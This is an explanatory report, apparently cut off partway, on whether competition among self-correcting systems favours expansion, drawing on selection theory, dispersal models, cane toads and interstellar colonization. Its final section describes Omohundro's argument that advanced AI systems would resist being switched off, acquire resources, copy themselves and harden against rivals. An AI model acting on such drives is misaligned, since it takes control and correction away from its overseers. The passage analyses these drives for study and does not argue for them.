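# Whether competition among many steering systems turns robustness into expansion

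## What robust steering, expansion and selection mean

In this report, a steering system is any physical system that reliably ends up in one of a few states from many different starting points, and returns there after being disturbed. A heated house returns to its set temperature after someone leaves a window open, and a tree that loses a branch keeps growing upward. The term covers machines, organisms and groups of people, and a system doesn't need a mind to qualify.

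Steering does not by itself involve growth. A thermostat can hold one room at twenty degrees for thirty years without producing more thermostats or controlling more rooms. According to a well-known argument, this changes when many steering systems share an environment and depend on the same limited supplies. Some systems take more than others and guard what they take, which leaves less for the rest, and over time they make up a growing share of what exists. If the argument is sound, a population of systems that merely hold steady will not last once something that grows appears among them.

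People who accept some version of the claim that competition turns robustness into expansion disagree about why this happens. Some think selection among the systems is enough, while others think the systems expand because each can predict its rivals. Other people doubt the claim, since competition may favour thrift or restraint over growth. The disagreement is hard to follow without fixed meanings for robustness, expansion and selection, because people often use these words as if each implied the others.

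### Steering toward a target

The definition of steering comes from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization*, which uses the term "optimizing system". Such a system reaches a small set of states, called the target set, from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction. It keeps moving toward the target set when something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's everyday example is a team of builders putting up a house in a closed chamber with food, beds, lighting, building materials and a blueprint. The target set contains the arrangements of material that match the blueprint. The basin contains every arrangement in which there are still capable builders and usable materials. If someone pulls down a wall at night and moves some of the planks, the builders find the planks in the morning, put the wall back and carry on. Construction stops if someone burns all the planks or kills the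 builders. Every basin has an edge like this, and Flint says a system "dies" when it is pushed past that edge.

Robustness is the range of disturbances after which a system still returns to its course. It depends on how many aspects of the system tolerate disturbance and how much each tolerates. A system can be very robust to one kind of disturbance and very fragile to another. For example, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley still gets there after a shove, but a fence stops it. Adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom makes the fence matter much less, because the robot can lift the ball over it. But the robot also adds a weakness, since one flipped bit in its memory may disable it or reverse its goal.

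Something can last a long time without being a steering system, because it may have no tendency to return when displaced. A satellite stays in orbit for years, but if something nudges it, it stays in the new orbit. Water stays in a capped bottle, but a drop outside the bottle does not move into it. A rock on a beach also lasts without any tendency to return.

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, reached nearly the same idea by defining a goal as an attractor, a set of states that a system falls into and returns to after a disturbance. Heylighen adds that the attractor must be far from equilibrium, which roughly means that a flow of energy has to keep the system going. According to *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), this requirement excludes the self-moving patterns of Lenia, a simulated world with no explicit variable for energy, even though they pass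 many of the classic tests for goal-directedness. It remains open whether the shape of the basin alone could supply a general measure. *Defining optimization*, a reference page on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), reports that nobody has yet produced an accepted formal definition, and it counts plain attractors as optimizers, though boring ones. A loose definition is enough for the question of expansion, and perhaps better, since it has to include both thermostats and bacteria.

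### Robustness without growth

Thermostats are the clearest example of steering without expansion, because reaching the target temperature doesn't enlarge the system or the range of temperatures it can correct. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from the Brussels research centre CLEA, lists thermostats with hearts and immune cells as things that pursue goals and correct themselves. A thermostat's target set is a narrow band of temperatures, and its basin is every temperature that the heater can correct.

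A system with more resources in reserve can often absorb larger shocks. A bigger boiler, for example, would let the same thermostat keep a house warm on colder nights, but the thermostat has no mechanism for acquiring one.

The same separation can be checked cell by cell in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each on or off, that all update together by a fixed rule. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a group of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. An eater is a group of seven, shaped like a fish-hook, that stays unchanged unless something hits it. When a glider hits an eater at the right angle, both patterns deform, the glider vanishes, and the eater regains its shape within four generations, as LifeWiki's *Eater 1/Snippet* records. The eater then occupies the same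 seven cells as before the collision, and no other live cells remain.

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* turns this behaviour into a definition. The definition uses a pattern *p*, a set *C* of possible surroundings for it, and a property *P* of the whole board. The pattern is robust for *P* within *C* if, for every surrounding in *C*, the board containing *p* eventually has property *P*. For the eater, *C* contains boards with only gliders heading toward it, and *P* is the property of being empty apart from the eater. The larger *C* is, and the more restrictive *P* is, the more the pattern looks like a steering system. A block (four live cells in a square) does not qualify, because it just sits there and is easy to disrupt. A glider does not qualify either, because, like the satellite, it keeps its new course after being deflected.

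The definition gives no settled way to measure the sizes of *C* and *P*, and it makes any finite pattern trivially robust against stray cells that would have died anyway. Still, it does not mention growth. An eater could absorb a million gliders, one after another with enough time between them, and remain seven cells. *Optimization Concepts* also describes a hypothetical "mobile eater" that would move around the board looking for patterns to consume. It would be more robust than a stationary eater and would keep more of the board clear, but it would not need to grow or copy itself.

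### Targets that consist in expansion

The definition also allows a target that consists in growth. A tree is a partial example, since it grows toward its maximum size and then stops. The physics of moving sugars up and down the trunk sets that limit. A person working to make money aims for a high bank balance. Flint remarks that this target has no upper bound, so the person can keep making progress without ever reaching an end point.

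Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, gave two purer cases in a critical review of the essay. She observed that, by its definition, bacteria are optimizing for infection and a vacuum bubble is optimizing for expansion. The bubble is a hypothetical from particle physics. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a region that dropped to that state could spread outward and convert whatever it reached. The bubble computes nothing, but it would take in more and more of the universe, and hardly any disturbance would stop it.

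Kosoy objected that a notion of "optimization risk" that covers pandemics, vacuum bubbles and runaway global warming along with AI leaves out what sets AI apart, which is learning. An agent can steer any of a large class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The remedies for a pandemic and for a dangerous learner are also very different, so grouping the two risks does not help anyone find either remedy.

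The objection seems right about agents, and a definition of agency probably does need to include learning. But for the question about competition, it is useful to have a broader definition that also covers things that don't learn. An argument based on selection alone ought to apply to these things and an argument based on foresight cannot, so excluding them would make the two arguments hard to tell apart.

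The bubble expands with no rivals, no population and no shortage of anything, so competition plays no part in explaining its growth. Competition can explain growth only where some of the systems start with a bounded target and growth spreads anyway, either because the mix of systems changes or because individual systems change how they behave.

### Copies, resources and territory

Expansion can mean an increase in the number of copies, in the resources each system holds, or in the territory it defends. Territory here means a region from which a system keeps others out, whether or not it uses what is there. Any of the three can increase without the others. When a bacterium divides, the number of copies goes up, but each starts with about half the material. The person with the growing bank balance has more resources but is still one person. A mobile eater that patrolled a wider stretch of the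 board would defend more territory with the same few cells.

Sometimes the answer depends on what one counts. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) discusses Pando, a quaking aspen grove that has lasted for thousands of years by clonal propagation, sending up new stems from its existing roots. Pando has made a great many copies if one counts stems, but it is a single plant that has become very large if one counts root systems.

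An argument for expansion in one of these senses does not automatically apply to the others. Even if fast copiers will outnumber slow ones, each copy may hold very little and may never fight over a border. Bacteria in a flask, for example, can multiply enormously without any one of them getting bigger.

### What selection requires

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that comes about because some types survive, grow or reproduce more than others. The most cited statement of its conditions is from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three:

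- Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
- The different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success, which biologists call fitness).
- Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

Lewontin wrote that the population will change while all of these conditions hold. A later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* presents alongside the original, requires offspring to resemble their parents in their traits, but not in their reproductive success. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why this weaker requirement is enough. If tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects reproductive success and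 so nobody has inherited an advantage.

The conditions are very general. They don't require a particular mechanism of inheritance, so it could be cultural or genetic, and Lewontin applied them to molecules, cells and whole populations. They also don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Darwin came to the idea of selection through Malthus and the pressure of population on food, but Lewontin considered competition over something in short supply "not integral to the argument".

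Selection can happen without competition. In the broth, the slower strain keeps growing while its share of the total shrinks, which is dilution. Displacement, where a system loses what it already had to others that grow, requires a conflict over something.

A standard formula, which Arthur uses to connect Lewontin's conditions to a wider theory, shows how little selection has to do with absolute amounts. Let *p* be the share of the population that belongs to some type, and *s* the advantage of that type over the alternative. For small *s*, the share changes over time at the rate

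$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p\,(1-p).$$

The rate is zero if the type has no advantage (*s* = 0) or if everybody already belongs to one type (*p* = 0 or *p* = 1). The formula therefore includes both differential success and variation, and it accounts for heredity by assuming that each type breeds true. It doesn't include population size, so the same shift in shares can happen while the total grows, stays constant or collapses. Inferring expansion from selection requires a further fact about what the winning type does.

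### Surviving, growing and reproducing

Success can take several forms, including surviving longer and reproducing faster, and Godfrey-Smith gives a simple example of each. In the case called "culling", a disease kills individuals of type B faster than individuals of type A, and nobody reproduces. The mix changes through deaths alone, which can be called sorting by survival. In the other case, every individual splits into exactly two, but type A takes one day and type B takes two. Type A then multiplies by 2 each day and type B by √2, or about 1.41. Every individual has the same number of offspring, so type A's share grows only because it reproduces faster.

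A population can also change because some of its members grow, even if none die or reproduce. Physicists study a similar process called coarsening, in which large clusters grow at the expense of small ones. *Natural selection as coarsening* (2017) treats natural selection as the same kind of process and holds that it doesn't require growth, replication or heredity. Godfrey-Smith is stricter and thinks it is largely right to deny that culling alone is evolution by natural selection.

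The form success takes affects the direction of change. Sorting by survival favours whatever lasts, whether it consumes resources or is inert like a rock. Arthur, whose theory rests on persistence, defines an adaptation as a feature that makes a state last longer, which gives no reason to expect anything large. Differential growth leads more directly to systems with more resources each, and differential reproduction to more copies of the type that reproduces faster, at least while supplies last. Defending territory contributes to success through these three forms, by helping the defender survive or grow or by preventing others from doing so.

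### The argument in premises

Lewontin gives an example of both kinds of steering in one body. When an injury destroys tissue, certain cells divide faster than usual, then return to their normal rate once the repair is complete. In a tumour this feedback no longer works. The cells keep dividing rapidly, compete with the normal cells and eventually crowd them out. The healthy cells resemble what one might call holders, systems that keep a fixed stock of resources, and the tumour cells resemble growers, which use their resources to get more.

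The general argument is that this is what to expect wherever holders and growers meet:

1. Many steering systems share an environment, and the resources they need are finite.
2. One system's steering disturbs the steering of others.
3. The systems are of different types, and some types acquire and defend more than others.
4. These differences persist, within a system over time or from a system to its copies.
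5. Therefore the types that acquire and defend more come to prevail.

Premise 1 adds scarcity, which Lewontin's conditions do not require. Lewontin does, however, mention a fuller set of axioms by Williams that includes a Malthusian limit on population size.

Premise 2 counts rivals among the perturbations in the definition of steering. Suppose the builders, who had the chamber to themselves, are joined by a second team that has a different blueprint but uses the same pile of planks. Each team's ordinary work then affects the other team as the intruder's visit at night did. Both recover for a while. Once the pile runs out, every plank in one house is missing from the other, and at least one team may end up outside its basin. The premise is false if the teams work in separate chambers, as it is for two eaters that sit far apart on a large board and never meet the same glider.

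Premises 3 and 4 are Lewontin's variation and heredity, narrowed to one trait. The list omits differential success, which the step to 5 depends on. Acquirers prevail only if the benefits of acquiring and defending more outweigh the burdens, so that they survive, grow or reproduce more. This is often true, but it is an additional claim, and it sometimes fails. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal hereditary particle outside the nucleus multiplies inside the cell and suppresses the normal one. The argument implies that the abnormal particle should take over, but individuals that carry only that particle die, so the two persist together in a stable mixture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that types also coexist when each does better the rarer it is, because each spreads from a small share until they settle at some intermediate balance.

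Those who hold that selection alone produces expansion accept all four premises and think that acquiring more benefits a system often enough for conclusion 5 to follow, even if no system predicts anything. Those who emphasise foresight accept premises 1 and 2 but do not need 3 and 4, because a system that can predict its rivals has a reason to acquire and defend before it suffers any loss, even if all the systems started out alike. Those who think competition often favours something else can accept premises 1 to 4 and deny that 5 follows, because taking and guarding more may use up more of a system's resources than it brings in.

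## The view that selection alone produces expansion

A population can fill up with expanding systems even if none of them aims at growth or can detect its rivals. According to the view that selection alone produces expansion, it is enough that some types add to what they hold while others don't, and that the difference lasts. The core of the argument is close to simple arithmetic, but it is harder to show that real populations meet the conditions under which the arithmetic applies.

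### The replicator equation

The formula given earlier for the spread of a favoured type covers only two types. The replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary theory, covers any number of them. A type's share of the population rises if the type grows faster than the population's average and falls if it grows more slowly, and the change is proportional to the share the type already has. In symbols, let $x_i$ be the share of type *i* and $f_i$ its growth rate. Then

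$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average growth rate, weighted by share. With two types, this reduces to the earlier formula, and the advantage *s* is the difference between their growth rates.

The replicator equation follows from the definition of a share. If the amount $N_i$ of each type grows at the rate $f_i$, dividing each amount by their sum and differentiating gives the equation. The derivation uses no biology, so the equation applies equally to bacteria in broth and money in bank accounts.

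Like the earlier formula, it describes only each type's share of the population, so a type can take over even while the whole population shrinks. For that type to expand in absolute terms, its growth rate has to stay above zero, and it needs unused space or resources.

### Ninety-nine holders and one grower

Suppose an environment contains 1,000 units of some resource, 900 of which nobody owns. Ninety-nine holders have one unit each and keep it. One grower also starts with one unit but reinvests it, so the grower and any copies it makes together have 2 percent more after every cycle.

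| Cycle | Growers' units | Holders' units | Unclaimed units | Growers' share of all holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 900 | 1% |
| 100 | 7 | 99 | 894 | 7% |
| 200 | 52 | 99 | 849 | 35% |
| 232 | 99 | 99 | 802 | 50% |
| 300 | 380 | 99 | 521 | 79% |
| 344 | 901 | 99 | 0 | 90% |

The growers draw level after about 232 cycles, since 1.02 to the power of 232 is about 99. Four fifths of the pool is still free at that point, but the growers fill it by about cycle 344. A smaller advantage would delay this without changing the final division. At 0.2 percent per cycle, the growers would need about 2,300 cycles to draw level.

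The grower could be a mould, or a fund whose rules require it to reinvest every surplus. It doesn't have to want more or know that the holders exist.

At the end, the holders have what they started with, but their share has dropped from 99 percent to about 10. Whether this dilution affects them depends on what they do with their units. A thermostat controls its room just as well when there are a thousand other thermostats elsewhere. But a holder that has to bid against the growers for something is worse off, because its one unit now buys less.

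Displacement also requires that growers can take what holders already have. If they could do this as easily as they took from the pool, and kept growing at 2 percent, they would take all of the holders' 99 units within six cycles of the pool running out. This is an extreme case, because taking resources from an owner is usually harder than taking unclaimed ones.

Holders can also lose out without being robbed, because many steering systems need a steady supply of energy or spare parts. If one in a hundred of the holders' units wore out each cycle and the growers always took the replacements first, the holders would lose half their stock in about 69 cycles. The builders described earlier would be in this position if another team had used up the planks they needed for repairs.

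The example leaves out chance. A lone grower can die before it reproduces. If each member of its line leaves a Poisson-distributed number of offspring with a mean of 1.02, about 96 in 100 such lines die out. A slightly better grower may therefore have to arise many times before one takes hold.

### Lotka's argument from energy

The example doesn't explain why growers should exist or where their 2 percent comes from. Alfred Lotka, an American biophysicist, gave an answer in terms of energy in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922). He began with the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's remark that organisms fundamentally contend for available energy, the kind that can still do work. Lotka argued that organisms that are better at capturing this energy and using it to preserve their own kind will make up more of the living world, in number or in mass.

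So far this only diverts energy from one species to another. Lotka then considered sources of energy that no organism is using yet. A type that can tap such a source can multiply without taking energy from other organisms, and as it does, the total flow through living things rises. The flow can rise because there is more living matter, or because the same amount turns over faster. Lotka illustrated faster turnover with American farming, which at the time produced enough food for about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers raised two a year, the same land could support twice as many people, although the fields would hold no more plant matter at any moment.

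Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to make this energy flow "a maximum, so far as compatible with the constraints", but left the meaning of that qualification for later work. Selection can only work on types that exist, so Lotka distinguished the influences that select types from those that generate them. Given the enormous variety of possible organisms, Lotka thought it probable that suitable ones would turn up sooner or later, but did not prove it. Bettencourt is less cautious, writing in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, a modern introduction to the paper, that the idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, finds that Lotka's principle can be restated in terms of later entropy principles only under rather stringent additional conditions.

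The view that selection alone produces expansion depends most on a supply of unused energy. Lotka expected the most economical organism to have the advantage when the energy supply is fixed, which is one starting point for the idea that competition can reward frugality. When the supply can grow, economy still helps, but Lotka expected that competing types would eventually be equally economical and that the one better at tapping unused sources would win.

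James Johnstone's *The Mechanism of Life* had concluded instead that living processes slow the dissipation of energy, partly because selection weeds out wasteful activity in animals. Lotka replied that when animals first appeared in a world of plants, they must have sped up dissipation. Even if animals later became less wasteful, one would have to show that plants and animals together dissipated less energy.

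Lotka's maximum concerns the flow through the whole system, which can rise because there are more organisms, even if none of them gets larger. In *Energy and Evolution*, Van Valen later proposed that selection maximizes "expansive energy", the energy that goes into growth and reproduction, and treated a change in the size of a lasting unit as part of fitness. On that account, the grower in the example could be a single system that gets bigger and never copies itself.

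### Dispersal in a full habitat

Lotka's argument for a rising energy flow stops applying once no energy is left unused, but the pressure to spread can continue. Hamilton and May (1977) showed in *Dispersal in stable habitats* that a parent should send a high fraction of its offspring away even if the habitat is uniform and predictable and most of the travellers die.

In the simplest version of their model, a habitat has a fixed number of sites, each supporting one adult plant. Every year, each plant produces a very large number of seeds and dies. Some seeds stay and some leave. Each seed that leaves survives the journey with probability *p* (earlier, *p* meant a share of the population) and lands at a random site. All the seeds at a site have an equal chance of becoming its next adult. All sites are equally good, so a seed gains nothing from the new place itself.

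Suppose no plant sends any seeds away at first, so every site passes from parent to offspring indefinitely and the plants are holders. Then a mutant appears that sends away a fraction *d′* of its seeds. No outside seeds arrive at its own site, so one of the seeds that stayed is certain to win it. The seeds it sends away win another *pd′* sites on average. If nine in ten of those seeds die and the mutant sends away a fifth of its seeds, it leaves 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.02 adult offspring on average. This is the same 2 percent growth as in the example of holders and growers, but here every additional site is taken from another family, because there is no unclaimed pool.

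As dispersal spreads, plants also have to defend their own sites against arriving seeds, and this sets a limit. Kisdi (2016), in *Dispersal polymorphism in stable habitats*, goes through the calculation. If the other plants all send away a fraction *d*, the number of sites that a mutant's offspring can expect to win is

$$W = \frac{1-d'}{1-d'+pd} + \frac{p\,d'}{1-d+pd}.$$

The first term is the chance of keeping the home site, where the seeds that stayed compete with the *pd* that arrive (both measured as fractions of one plant's seed output). The second term is the expected number of sites won elsewhere.

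The fraction *d* is stable if a mutant cannot do better by sending away slightly more or slightly fewer. At that point, the chance lost at home equals the chance gained elsewhere. Differentiating *W* with respect to *d′* and then setting *d′* = *d* gives

$$\frac{pd}{(1-d+pd)^2} = \frac{p}{1-d+pd}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d^* = \frac{1}{2-p}.$$

The stable fraction is two thirds if half of the travellers survive, and about 53 percent if one in ten survives. It stays above one half even as the survival rate approaches zero.

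The number of plants never changes, and each still has one site. Hamilton and May point out that the stable strategy is not the best one for the population, since many seeds die in transit and the survivors fill no additional sites. A mutation that makes a family expand can therefore spread even though the population stays the same size.

This result depends on two features of the model. First, the adults die every year, which opens every site to competition. An adult that lived forever and could not be displaced would lose nothing to seeds from other sites. Second, the seeds that stay at a site are all siblings, so a seed that stays and wins may only be beating its siblings. *Dispersal in stable habitats* inspired later models with several plants per patch, in which seeds compete with fewer relatives. *Kin selection of time travel*, which applies the same reasoning to dormancy, notes that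 selection favours less dispersal in those models, though competition among relatives still matters a good deal.

Kisdi studied a habitat that combines single sites with one very large patch. Siblings barely compete in the large patch, and the risk of dying in transit selects against dispersal there. Whenever some seeds die in transit, the model has a stable mixture of two types. One never disperses and lives only in the large patch, while the other sends away at least half of its seeds. So holders can coexist with growers indefinitely if part of the environment suits holders.

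### Cane toads and the moving frontier

Dispersal should bring more benefit where organisms can reach unoccupied land, and biologists have watched this happen with cane toads in Australia. People brought the toads to northeastern Queensland in 1935 to control insect pests, and they have been spreading across the country ever since. The front advanced by about 10 kilometres a year until about the 1960s, according to Cane Toads in Oz, a website by toad researchers. In 2006 Live Science reported about 30 miles (roughly 50 kilometres) a year. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) gives a speed of 55 to 60 kilometres a year.

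Researchers compared the toads themselves, because the front could also have sped up by reaching easier country. The team whose work Live Science described waited about 40 miles east of Darwin, in an area the toads had not reached. The first toads to arrive had legs up to 6 percent longer than average, and shorter-legged toads followed. *Cane toad pioneers speed up invasions* (2013) reports that toads tracked at the front moved more than twice as far per year as toads tracked at the same site a few years later.

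*Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) makes the broadest comparison, combining 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads in French Guiana, Hawai'i and Australia. The distance moved per day rose from about 20 metres to about 200 as the toads crossed tropical Australia. Toads in French Guiana, part of the species' native range, are fairly sedentary too, so it is unlikely that the front toads had kept an old habit which the settled ones lost. In Australia, the habit of returning to the same shelter seems to have changed first, before nightly journeys grew longer.

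The difference is also partly hereditary. Hudson and colleagues cite experiments in which toads bred in captivity under the same conditions inherited their parents' rate of dispersal and tendency to travel in straight lines. Their own scans show that toads from recently invaded areas have longer upper forelimb bones but shorter hind legs than toads from long-settled Queensland, which complicates the story about long legs. This build seems to suit many short bounds in a row. Hind legs are relatively longer at the very front than a little way behind it, but they have become shorter over the invasion as a whole.

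Ordinary selection could explain all this if fast toads leave more offspring, perhaps because they reach food before others do. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011) describe another mechanism, spatial sorting, in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*. The fastest toads reach the front, whichever traits make them fast, and breed with each other because slower toads are left behind. Some of their offspring inherit endurance from one parent and a tendency to travel in straighter lines from the other. These offspring get further than either parent and breed with others that have done the same.

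Shine, Brown and Phillips compare the process to a rowing race with randomly assigned crews. If the organisers occasionally stop the race and swap rowers between boats that are close together, the leading boats swap good rowers with each other. Some crews at the front keep getting better, although the number of good rowers in the race doesn't change.

Spatial sorting can make toads faster even if fast toads don't leave more offspring. The three biologists built a simulation in which the genes for dispersal had no effect on survival or reproduction. They found no net selection on those genes after 500 generations in a space with no frontier, but after 100 generations of expansion into empty space, genes for high dispersal were common at the front. Spatial sorting could even work against ordinary selection, because the traits that make toads fast also cause spinal injuries, and highly mobile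 toads die at a higher rate.

It is less clear how much of the toads' acceleration is due to sorting. The 2011 paper says there was not enough data to separate it from selection, and the 2021 review concludes that both contributed, since an uncrowded front also favours fast reproduction. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, tested sorting more directly, with bean beetles spreading through identical experimental landscapes. They disrupted sorting in some invasions but not others. After ten generations, the beetles had spread 8.9 percent farther where sorting could operate, which is a real but not huge effect. Sorting also made the speed of invasion much less predictable.

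A frontier doesn't always produce faster toads. The southern front, in New South Wales, has moved at less than 10 kilometres a year, and toads there don't travel the way the northwestern ones do, probably because cold nights hold them back. Toads in Hawai'i also stayed sedentary, with little empty habitat ahead of them and dry ground that makes long trips dangerous. Fast toads haven't replaced slow ones everywhere, either. These expanders have taken over the edge of the population, but most of the holders remain where they were, and toads in long-settled parts of Queensland still move very little.

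### Hanson's burning commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to interstellar colonization. He wanted to replace astronomers' intuitions about alien societies with a model with explicit assumptions. In his model, small "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars and grow colonies there, which launch more seeds. An empty oasis belongs to whoever gets there first, because property rights would be very hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonists value different things, and each colony is free to act on its own preferences.

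If this goes on long enough, the leading edge will contain only colonists who move at the highest average speed that a lineage can sustain. Any group that could go faster without dying out would have pulled ahead and become the leading edge itself. In the model, the colonists at the edge maximize

$$\frac{x}{T} \quad\text{subject to}\quad G \ge 1,$$

where *x* is the distance between one colony and the next, *T* is the time from one landing to the next, and *G* is the expected number of a colony's seeds that survive the trip. At a stable edge, *G* equals exactly 1. A colony may launch a trillion seeds, but on average only one succeeds. Hamilton and May's plants are in much the same position, with an enormous output of seeds and, on average, one successor each.

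Leaving an oasis as early as possible is a mistake, even though speed is what counts. The time *T* includes the years spent growing there, but a colony that leaves too soon can make so few seeds that probably none will arrive. If a seed's risk of destruction is the same for every unit of distance, colonists at the edge wait until local growth starts to slow, then send out nearly all their seeds at about the same time.

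Hanson likens the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use up whatever supports fast growth, then move on. They ignore resources that yield slowly, possibly including most of a star's light and mass. If colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry after the front instead of building anything that lasts. The colonized region grows very quickly, but most of it ends up nearly empty, so what the colonists hold at any one time grows little. Hanson suggests that a wave of colonization could therefore have passed our region long ago and left the solar system untouched.

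Unlike the mould, which grows blindly, the colonists in this model plan ahead and have expectations about what other colonies will do. But their planning serves a preference for speed, and selection explains why colonists at the edge have that preference. Colonists with other preferences may have planned equally well, but they are no longer at the edge.

Selection can also work against expansion. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who argued that the distances between stars confine each civilization to a finite system, so only those that give up material growth will survive. Papagiannis was describing survival in a closed environment, while Hanson describes a race through an open one. Which of them is right depends heavily on whether civilizations can leave their home systems before they reach the limits to growth there.

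Hanson's conclusion also depends on selection acting over many generations. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilization could settle the universe, notes that short hops give evolutionary pressures many generations to act. Sending probes over very long distances leaves only a few generations, and competition within the civilization might then lead to a different strategy. Slower waves of colonists could also come through later and use what the fast ones left, which Hanson calls perhaps the most serious omission from the model. The colonists also might not act independently. In a later version, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

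### Lasting differences and available resources

Selection produces expansion only if the difference between holders and growers lasts as long as the spread takes, which is hundreds of cycles in the numerical example. If the growers had stopped reinvesting after 100 cycles, they would have ended up with 7 units out of 106, and the population would have looked stable. Most mammals stop growing at adult size, and a grower with a similar limit would leave most of the pool untouched unless it also made copies.

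Genes make such differences last in toads. It's less obvious what would make them last in systems that can change their behaviour within a lifetime. Hanson has to assume that colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, and lists drift in those preferences as a subject for further work. But changes in behaviour don't always weaken the case. If holders start to copy successful growers, the difference between the types disappears because everyone is now expanding.

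Growers also need resources that are either unclaimed or open to seizure. Lotka's organisms have untapped energy and the toads have empty country. Hamilton and May's plants have neither, but they can compete for each site when its owner dies. If every resource had an owner that never died and could not be robbed, the growers' growth rate would be zero, like the holders', and the shares would stop changing. However, the supply of unclaimed resources can increase when a new type can use something no earlier type could, such as a new source of energy. That type can then grow even if everything else has an owner.

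Selection cannot act on a population of identical holders. If no variant ever appeared, they would keep holding what they have, no matter how much around them was unclaimed. Expansion could then begin only if the holders themselves changed what they did.

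## The view that each system's foresight does the work

A holder that can predict its rivals may have a reason to start growing before it has lost anything. Suppose the builders in the closed chamber need a hundred more planks to finish the house, and they hear that a second team will arrive next week and use the same pile. While they had the chamber to themselves, they could leave those planks on the pile until they were ready for them. Now it is safer to carry them indoors tonight and lock the door. The builders then hold and guard more than before, even though the blueprint hasn't changed and nobody has run short of anything.

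On this view, the modest systems don't have to die out, because each of them can become a grower.

### Reasons to keep running and to acquire

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the best-known version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, illustrates these drives with a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

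Once switched off, the robot plays no more games, so outcomes in which it is off rank very low by its own standard. If it chooses actions by their expected results, it will choose ones that keep it on. It will also seek resources, because more computing power would improve its search for good moves and money would pay for chess books and tutors. Survival and wealth matter only as means to its goal, which is why Omohundro expected the same drives in systems with almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that the argument about survival was simple enough for a nine-year-old nephew to follow and explain to friends.

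*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a condition under which the part about resources holds. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of plans open to a system now, and $\Pi_2$ the set open to it once it has more resources. If every plan in $\Pi_1$ is also in $\Pi_2$, with the same value and no added drawbacks, then the best plan in $\Pi_2$ is at least as good as the best plan in $\Pi_1$. But real acquisition takes time, changes the environment and can provoke others, so the old plans may not keep their value. For example, builders who haul planks all night will build more slowly the next day. The paper concludes that resources are useful for some goals in some environments, which is a much weaker claim than a universal drive to acquire them.

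### What the presence of rivals adds

The chess robot could use more computers even if it were alone in the universe, so, like the vacuum bubble, it would expand without competition. Rivals matter because they affect how soon something is worth acquiring, where a system can get it, and how much of its resources the system must devote to defence.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro pointed out that a system that reaches a resource early can use it for longer and can also keep others from using it. Without rivals, only the longer use matters, and it may matter little. A system that has no use for a distant asteroid for a thousand years loses little by ignoring it for the first nine hundred, unless it has a rival that may take the asteroid in that time.

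Each system can also get resources from its rivals, by trade or theft. Since the rivals can reason in the same way, each system has to protect what it has. Omohundro expected systems to harden their hardware, guard against intrusion and deception, and spread copies of themselves over many places so that no single loss is fatal. Foresight can therefore lead to all three kinds of expansion, in copies, resources and territory.

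Competitors can exploit bad reasoning. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever, and a competitor who notices this can keep selling them tickets. Omohundro observed that markets and natural selection put pressure only on flaws that competitors are already exploiting. A system that can inspect and modify itself has a reason to look for flaws that nobody has found yet and fix them before they do harm, provided the search doesn't take too many resources.

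But anticipating rivals doesn't always require more resources. Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the example of a system that adds a desire for retaliation to its own goals and lets its rivals see the change. The threat is credible because the system would now retaliate even when doing so would leave it worse off. If the threat deters rivals, the system defends its territory without acquiring anything.

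### The strategy-stealing assumption

The outcome of the earlier example of ninety-nine holders and one grower changes if the holders have foresight. Each of the hundred systems starts with one unit, and 900 units are unclaimed. Suppose every holder predicts that the pool will run out and starts to reinvest at the grower's rate of 2 percent per cycle. The hundred systems together then own 100 × 1.02<sup>t</sup> units after *t* cycles. This total reaches 1,000 and exhausts the pool after about 116 cycles, compared with 344 when only one system was growing. Each system has expanded tenfold, to ten units, but its share has stayed at 1 percent throughout, so the replicator equation shows no selection.

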